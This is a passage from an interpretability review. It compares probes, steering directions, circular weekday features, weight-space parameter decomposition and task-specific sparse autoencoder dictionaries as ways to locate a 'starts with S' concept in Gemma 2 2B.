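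A probe's direction doesn't depend on dictionary size or sparsity, and it hardly depends on the random seed. With a small penalty on the size of the weights, the training problem has only one minimum, so two runs on the same labeled data should find the same direction. Chanin and colleagues trained their probes on 80% of the tokens and tested them on the rest. Testing on separate tokens matters because a probe with thousands of weights can fit even random labels if there are few enough examples.

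Labeled examples can also supply a direction without a classifier. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) took the difference between a model's activations for late and early times of day, after removing the small part that overlapped with differences between weekdays. They changed the activation vector at the weekday in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the vector towards "late" made the predicted time 1.1 hours later, and moving it towards "early" made the time 1.8 hours earlier. A change of the same size in a random direction shifted the prediction by less than 0.03 hours.

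The researcher's main remaining choice is the label, and a probe can succeed with a label that matches no single category in the model. Suppose a model has perpendicular directions $\mathbf{s}$ and $\mathbf{t}$ for words starting with "S" and "T". Then $(\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{t})\cdot\mathbf{x}$ is 1 for words that start with either letter and 0 for all others. A probe for "starts with S or T" would be perfectly accurate, although the model has only the two separate features. The opposite error is also possible, since a researcher who probed the Othello model only for "black" and "white" would have underestimated what it represents.

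A probe therefore identifies which tokens the direction covers much better than a latent does, but it doesn't show that the model treats those tokens as one category. Showing that requires ablations, as with "short".

### Circles and other shapes

A concept might also need more than one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) calls a feature with several dimensions reducible if, after some rotation and shift, it separates into simpler parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Its examples are latitude and longitude, which are independent, and breeds of dog, which exclude each other. Points on a circle are irreducible. If the horizontal coordinate is 1, the vertical one must be 0, so the two aren't independent, and this remains true however the circle is rotated.

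Engels and colleagues use sparse autoencoders to search for multi-dimensional features, such as circles. A dictionary tends to cover a circle with many latents that have similar directions, so they link all latents whose cosine similarity is above a threshold and treat each connected cluster as a candidate. They then reconstruct the activations from that cluster alone and examine their shape. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, this produced circles with the days of the week and the months in order. The method uses splitting, otherwise a nuisance, as a clue to these features, but it still depends on a dictionary and on the threshold.

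Engels and colleagues also report interventions showing that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to add days to a weekday. Gupta and colleagues cite a later finding that a model can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without using the circle in the computation.

Researchers have asked whether the weekday circle is continuous. In Llama 3.1 8B, they averaged the activations for each weekday and drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. The shortest closed route through the averages follows the calendar, which is one of 360 possible orders, so the order of the days is a robust finding. But the researchers drew the parts of the curve between the days, so those parts don't show that the circle is continuous.

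To test whether the model uses those parts, they moved the activation vector along the curve at an early layer and measured the effect on later layers. The effect was small near a weekday and large between two weekdays, so the model's behavior changed in seven steps. When they moved the vector close to the output instead, the behavior changed smoothly, which explains the smooth response found in earlier work. The answer therefore depends on the layer where they move the vector.

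They also looked for inputs that fall between the days:

- **Time of day.** Clock times shifted the vectors by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases like "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours.
- **Uncertainty.** For sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the vectors moved towards the center of the circle but stayed in line with one of the two days.
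- **Ordinary web text.** Vectors for the same day were widely scattered, but mostly because the preceding text shifted all seven days together. After the researchers subtracted that shift, the scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius, leaving seven clusters.

They conclude that the weekdays are seven separate states arranged in a circle, like spokes. They note that weekdays are discrete to begin with, so a continuous concept such as color might behave differently. They are also unsure how reliably low sensitivity marks the regions a model uses.

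The irreducibility tests can't easily distinguish spokes from a ring. One test finds the straight band that contains the largest share of the points, since a large share suggests parts that exclude each other. At the band width Engels and colleagues use, an even ring would score about 22% and seven equally common points about 29%. Noise in a sample of real activations could easily hide that difference.

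So the order of the days seems to come from the model, while the curve between them looks like something the analyst added. Sparse autoencoders add something similar when they divide a circle into arcs.

### Mechanisms in the weights

Parameter decomposition looks for units in a model's weights rather than its activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) argues that training gradually writes a model's mechanisms into its weights, so it is natural to look for them there. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) presents the approach partly as a response to feature splitting, because activation-based methods have not provided a canonical way to divide up a model.

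The method writes the weights as a sum of components. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) lists four requirements:

- The components add up to the original weights.
- On any input, researchers can remove the inactive components, in any combination, without changing the output.
- Each component is as simple as possible.
- As few components as possible are active on each input.

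The smallest pieces have the form $\mathbf{u}\mathbf{v}^\top$. Each one measures how much of direction $\mathbf{v}$ is in an activation vector and outputs that amount of direction $\mathbf{u}$.

The last requirement resembles the sparsity penalty that causes absorption, so it is worth checking whether absorption can happen here too. Let $\mathbf{p}$ be the "starts with S" direction and $\mathbf{c}$ a perpendicular one for whatever else is specific to "short", so that the vector for "short" is $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}$. Suppose some weights read only $\mathbf{p}$ and write a direction $\mathbf{o}$ that favors the answer "S". Researchers could describe them with one component or with two:

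$$\mathbf{o}\mathbf{p}^\top = \mathbf{o}(\mathbf{p}-\mathbf{c})^\top + \mathbf{o}\mathbf{c}^\top.$$

In the second description, one component covers the other S-words and a separate one covers "short". Only one component is active on each word in either description, so the split doesn't reduce the number of active components, and its components are larger. The method should therefore select the general component, which covers all the S-words, including "short".

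The result can be different if the weights pass on both directions unchanged, because then

$$\mathbf{p}\mathbf{p}^\top + \mathbf{c}\mathbf{c}^\top = \mathbf{p}(\mathbf{p}-\mathbf{c})^\top + (\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c})\mathbf{c}^\top.$$

On "short", the left side uses two components and the right side uses one, so the right side lowers the average number of active components. The right side consists of exactly the encoder and decoder weights of the absorbing autoencoder in Chanin and colleagues' proof. But its components are larger by a factor of 1.41, so a penalty on the size of the active components would favor the left side. Whether absorption occurs then depends on how heavily the researcher weights the different requirements.

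Unlike an autoencoder's loss, this method takes account of how the model uses a direction, which fits Smith's view that meaning depends on use. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) acknowledges that the method also assumes the network is modular, with distinct parts doing different things on different inputs.

Researchers have made some of these choices less arbitrary. The earliest version required a fixed number of active components, while *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) trains a function that estimates how important each component is on each input. Other arbitrary choices have come back to save computation. The largest model for which *Targeted Recovery* reports a full decomposition has four blocks and 28 million parameters outside its embeddings, roughly a hundredth the size of Gemma 2 2B. The paper's own method decomposes only the weights that matter for a set of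 inputs the researcher selects.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) objects that earlier methods don't connect weight components to the features in the activations. It decomposes weights and activations together, so researchers can describe a component by the information it reads and writes. This makes the components easier to interpret but could bring back the problems of decomposing activations.

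### A dictionary for each task

The remaining proposal, which Leask and colleagues recommend, is to accept that no dictionary is the right one and choose by results. Chanin and colleagues' first-letter experiments show that the best choice can depend on the task, even for the same model and property. In the first half of Gemma 2 2B, single latents were best at detecting a word's first letter in dictionaries with an L0 of about 25 to 50. Dictionaries with an L0 of 75 to 150 worked best for changing the letter the model reports, and for this task those with about 16,000 latents did better than those with 65,000.

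The choice also involves trade-offs that no score can settle. Ameisen and colleagues say a smaller transcoder might give them the more general latents they often want, but would capture less of the model's computation.

A researcher needs labeled examples of a property to find out which dictionary detects it best. Those examples would be enough to train a probe, and no Gemma Scope latent detected first letters as well as a probe did. Choosing a dictionary by task therefore makes most sense when one dictionary has to serve many purposes, or when a researcher is exploring and doesn't yet know what to label.

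### Five answers for "starts with S"

The table applies each proposal to Gemma 2 2B. Only the probe's entry is based on experiments. The others are predictions of what each method would find, because none of the work described here fully applies those methods to this case.

| Proposal | What the model has | What covers "short" | What the researcher still chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group of latents | Several latents that favor the answer "S" | Latent 1085, as a member | The dictionary and the rule for membership |
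| Labeled direction | One direction | The same direction | The label and the examples |
| Subspace | One ray, or one place in an arrangement of all the letters | The same ray or place | The threshold, the plane and any curve through the points |
| Weight component | Weights that read the general direction | The same component, if the weights read nothing else | The balance between the requirements and the inputs |
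| Dictionary for the task | No claim about the model | Nothing, if the latent is 6510 | The task and the score |

The "starts with S" group may contain different latents on different prompts. Latent 6510 doesn't activate on a prompt about "short", so it wouldn't appear in the graph, and the group might contain only latent 1085. On a prompt about another word, the group might contain only 6510. These count as the same group only because the analyst gave them the same name. The group also doesn't isolate the letter, since 1085 represents the word "short" as well.

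A subspace seems unnecessary for first letters under Engels and colleagues' definition of a multidimensional feature. A word has only one first letter, so the 26 letters exclude one another, as breeds of dog do, and the feature reduces to simpler ones. This would change if the model arranged the letters in alphabetical order, as it arranges weekdays by the calendar. Researchers could test this by averaging the activations for each letter and checking whether the shortest route through the averages follows the alphabet.

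A natural place to look for concepts in the weights is around layer 18, where the model copies the first letter from the word to the end of the prompt. A word has only one first letter, so if each component handled a single letter, few would be active at once. But if these weights also copied other information about the word, a decomposition with absorption would again be possible.

The weight decomposition should find the same direction as the probe if the model reads that direction in the same way for every word. Agreement between the two would be stronger confirmation than another autoencoder could give, because weight decomposition uses different data and a different loss.

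The probe could serve as the standard here because people already had the category and a list of its instances. For categories nobody has thought of, researchers have to start with a method that works without labels, even if its latents have gaps.
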